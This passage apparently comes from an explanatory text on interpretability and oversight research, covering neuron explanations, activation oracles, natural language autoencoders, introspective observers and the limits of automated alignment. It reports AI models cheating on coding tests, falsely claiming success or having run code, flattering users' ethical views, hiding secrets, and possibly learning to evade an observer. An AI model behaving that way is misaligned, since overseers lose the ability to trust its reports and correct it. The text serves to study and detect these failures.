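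A neuron can also fire on years without affecting the model's answers about years. Researchers can test whether it affects them by changing its activation. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". Researchers run the prompt again, but set the neuron to the value it has when the prompt mentions 2000. If the model relies on this neuron to represent the year, it should now answer "2001". If it still answers "2024", that is evidence against the explanation, which people might have accepted if they had only looked at when the neuron fires.

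### OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2

The best-known early attempt to automate this work was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which covered all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2. OpenAI prompted GPT-4 to explain each neuron, rather than training a network on researchers' explanations. In a step called simulation, GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of some text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 meant that they rose and fell together perfectly.

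More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4.

Simulation tests how well an explanation predicts a neuron's activity, but the score depends on which passages are used. OpenAI used ten per neuron, five where the neuron fired most strongly and five picked at random. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" would nearly always get a perfect score. EleutherAI, a research group, also points out that simulation favours explanations that are too broad. If a neuron fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, predicting that it fires on every "stop" can still give a high correlation.

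Huang and colleagues ran a stricter test on 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the sentences that fitted its explanation, and only 50% of the sentences that made it fire fitted the explanation. For example, GPT-4 had explained one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron didn't fire on a sentence about Thursday. Among these 300, explanations with higher simulation scores did not do better on the stricter test.

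The explanations performed even worse when tested by changing the activations. On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's explanations linked to a concept affected the model's answers about as much as neurons picked at random. OpenAI had warned that its explanations described correlations and might fail on unfamiliar text.

Vague wording was also a problem. One explanation read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language than in English.

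### Learning from the results of experiments

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains models to predict the results of experiments on a model. In one kind of experiment, a model reads "Paris is the capital of" and answers "France". The researchers then replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and record whether the answer changes, and to what. In another, they remove a hint, such as "Hint: B", from a multiple-choice question and record the new answer. These results are the training labels, so the labels don't depend on human interpretation.

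The table gives the share of new cases in which each explainer correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what it would be.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

The hints changed the answer in about half of the cases, but untrained Qwen reported a change in only 8.6%. Training largely fixed this underreporting, and worked better when the model explained itself than when a different model explained it. The test cases were the same kinds as the training cases, so these results show little about unfamiliar experiments.

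Li and colleagues also trained explainers to describe features, which are patterns of activation that another tool had separated out. The explainers were trained to imitate labels written by an automated system much like OpenAI's, but they ended up slightly better than those labels. Activations simulated from the explainers' descriptions had a correlation of about 0.45 with the real activations, compared with 0.43 for the labels. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computing, while the explainer correctly described phrases that express contrast.

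The researchers examined 100 cases in which an explainer's description looked completely different from the label. The label was poor in about 43% of them, and the explainer had made a clear mistake in about 27%. Most of the rest involved features that were rarely active. The labels' mistakes probably varied from feature to feature, so training could average them out.

They then tested the explainers on whole activations, which mix many features, and on the difference between two activations. The explainers' correlations were about 0.50 and 0.32, compared with 0.39 and 0.19 for copying the description of the most similar training feature, so the explainers had learned something that carried over to unfamiliar inputs.

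### Asking questions about activations

Someone investigating a model usually has a particular question, such as whether it is withholding information. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer such questions. An activation oracle is a copy of a model with extra training. Its prompt contains activations from the original model in place of some tokens, followed by a question in ordinary language.

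Each of the roughly one million training examples included a question whose answer the researchers already knew from the text that produced the activations. Some questions were about instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others came from existing labelled datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?". The rest asked for the tokens just before or after the ones that had produced the activations.

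The tests were much further from the training data, which included no activations from fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). The tests used models fine-tuned to hide things. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle had to name details such as a person's favourite food when the text contained only the person's name. It was right about 14% of the time for open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5.

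None of these answers was in the text, so the oracles were getting information from the activations. But they were wrong most of the time on these two tests. Their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty, so they often answered even with little basis.

Good results mean less when the answer is in the text, because an oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader would. The human simulator in the SmartVault relies on the video in much the same way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, along with invented and vague answers. Its proposals include giving the oracle activations from several layers at once and training it on text that the model itself wrote.

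### Explanations without labels

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, so for anything else it depends on generalisation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labels for most of the training. One network turns an activation into a short text, and a second network tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both for a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

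1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both networks first learned from text summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to 0.3–0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The networks could have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. A bigger problem was that the texts often invented details about what the model had read, and this didn't become less common as the reconstructions improved. This may be partly because a false detail can still help the second network if it suggests the right theme. For example, naming the wrong Korean historical record still points towards Korean history. Themes were more reliable than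 details, and statements that recurred across several tokens were also more reliable.

The researchers also tested some explanations by changing the model's activations. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the explanation suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

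Some texts indicated that Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a test, though its answer had not mentioned this. Nobody can check that directly, so the researchers varied factors that should affect how likely it was, such as how realistic the prompts were. The share of transcripts with such texts generally changed as they expected. They use the share to compare situations, not as the probability that the model represents any one of them as a test.

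### Introspective oversight

Another approach is to train a model to answer questions about its own behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" to the model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares its weights with the assistant that talks to users and receives the same conversation. Because the observer has a separate role, developers can reward it only for accuracy.

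The labels come from the assistant's behaviour. For some questions, the researchers sampled five of the assistant's responses to a prompt and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write questions and answers about those responses. The observer had to answer the questions before seeing any response. For other questions, the researchers gave the assistant a hidden instruction, such as adopting a certain personality, and the observer had to work out from the response how the assistant was behaving.

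In a later stage, the observer learned to reason before answering. One task was to estimate how likely the assistant was to behave in a certain way after a change to the prompt. The penalty was the squared difference between this estimate and the actual frequency in samples. An estimate of 70% for a behavior that occurred in 90% of samples gives a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04.

The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that weren't in its training data. These included the assistant changing an ethical judgement to agree with the user, cheating on coding tasks, and falsely claiming to have run code. The scores below show how often each method ranked a case with the behaviour above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

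| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| Observer | 0.907 |

Honesty training helps less if a model has poor information about itself, because it can be wrong without being dishonest. The observer's training improves that information directly. Two larger models trained on the same labels scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the assistant matters. These scores don't show that the observer reports internal states, because it may just predict what the assistant does very well. The researchers leave this question open.

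The observer scored 0.907 when it answered immediately and 0.823 when it reasoned before stating a probability. The lower score was about the same as that of a much larger model reading the transcript. The tests covered one model, with only 40 cases for cheating on code, and none of the models had a deliberately hidden goal. The researchers advise developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer, which would be another form of reward model overoptimisation.

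### Alignment research that people can't judge

Predicting experiments works well as a training target because the predictions can be checked against results, but many other tasks in alignment research don't have results that anyone can check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents gradually take over this research, with each generation helping to establish that the next is safe. They argue that people could end up confidently deploying a dangerous system even if the agents aren't secretly trying to sabotage the work.

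Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what can be inferred from a test about behaviour too dangerous to test directly. For example, a model may do well on a set of honesty questions, but someone has to judge how much this indicates about a far more powerful system with real opportunities to cause harm.

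Combining many findings into one probability that a system is safe requires knowing whether their errors are independent. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 20%. The overall conclusion could therefore be far too confident even if the uncertainty estimate in each paper is correct.

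Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find, mainly because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to a model that it is being tested. Copies of the same agent are likely to share errors. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and some of it may rely on concepts that people can't follow.

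In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get a second chance if the first clear sign of a mistake is a catastrophe.

There is strong evidence that agents make errors, but so far many of these errors are easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. It is only a prediction that future training will leave mainly errors that people can't see, but the programs that fooled judges who had ten minutes to check them make it plausible.

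### Ways out and reasons for optimism

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents for such tasks. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers and rely on generalisation. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it could then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may only learn to predict a flawed measure. Developers would need either a theory that reliably predicts how agents generalise or a way to check the harder task.

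The second is scalable oversight, which means using methods such as debate to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many of these methods break a hard question into easier ones. This helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research. Existing methods also tend to rely on the answers combining by simple logic, so they don't account for cases such as ten papers sharing an assumption.

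Some arguments are more optimistic. If each generation of agents is only slightly more capable than the last, the research needed to align the next one may remain feasible. Some people also expect that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve performance on tasks that can't be checked. Models already write well, for example, although good writing has no exact test. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers could train for it directly.

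The work on explainers gives a better reason for hope. Judging whether an explanation of a network is right once seemed to require expert opinion, but researchers have turned part of that judgement into predictions that a program can check. They may be able to do the same for other parts of alignment research. In the automated researcher experiment, agents made rapid progress when they had a score to improve, but they also found ways to cheat, and people had chosen the score.

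Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that could show how serious the problem is. In one, non-experts would supervise agents on tasks that experts can mark. In another, agents would continue real research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended, so the researchers would already know the results. In a third, one group would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another group would try to find them with its own AI help.
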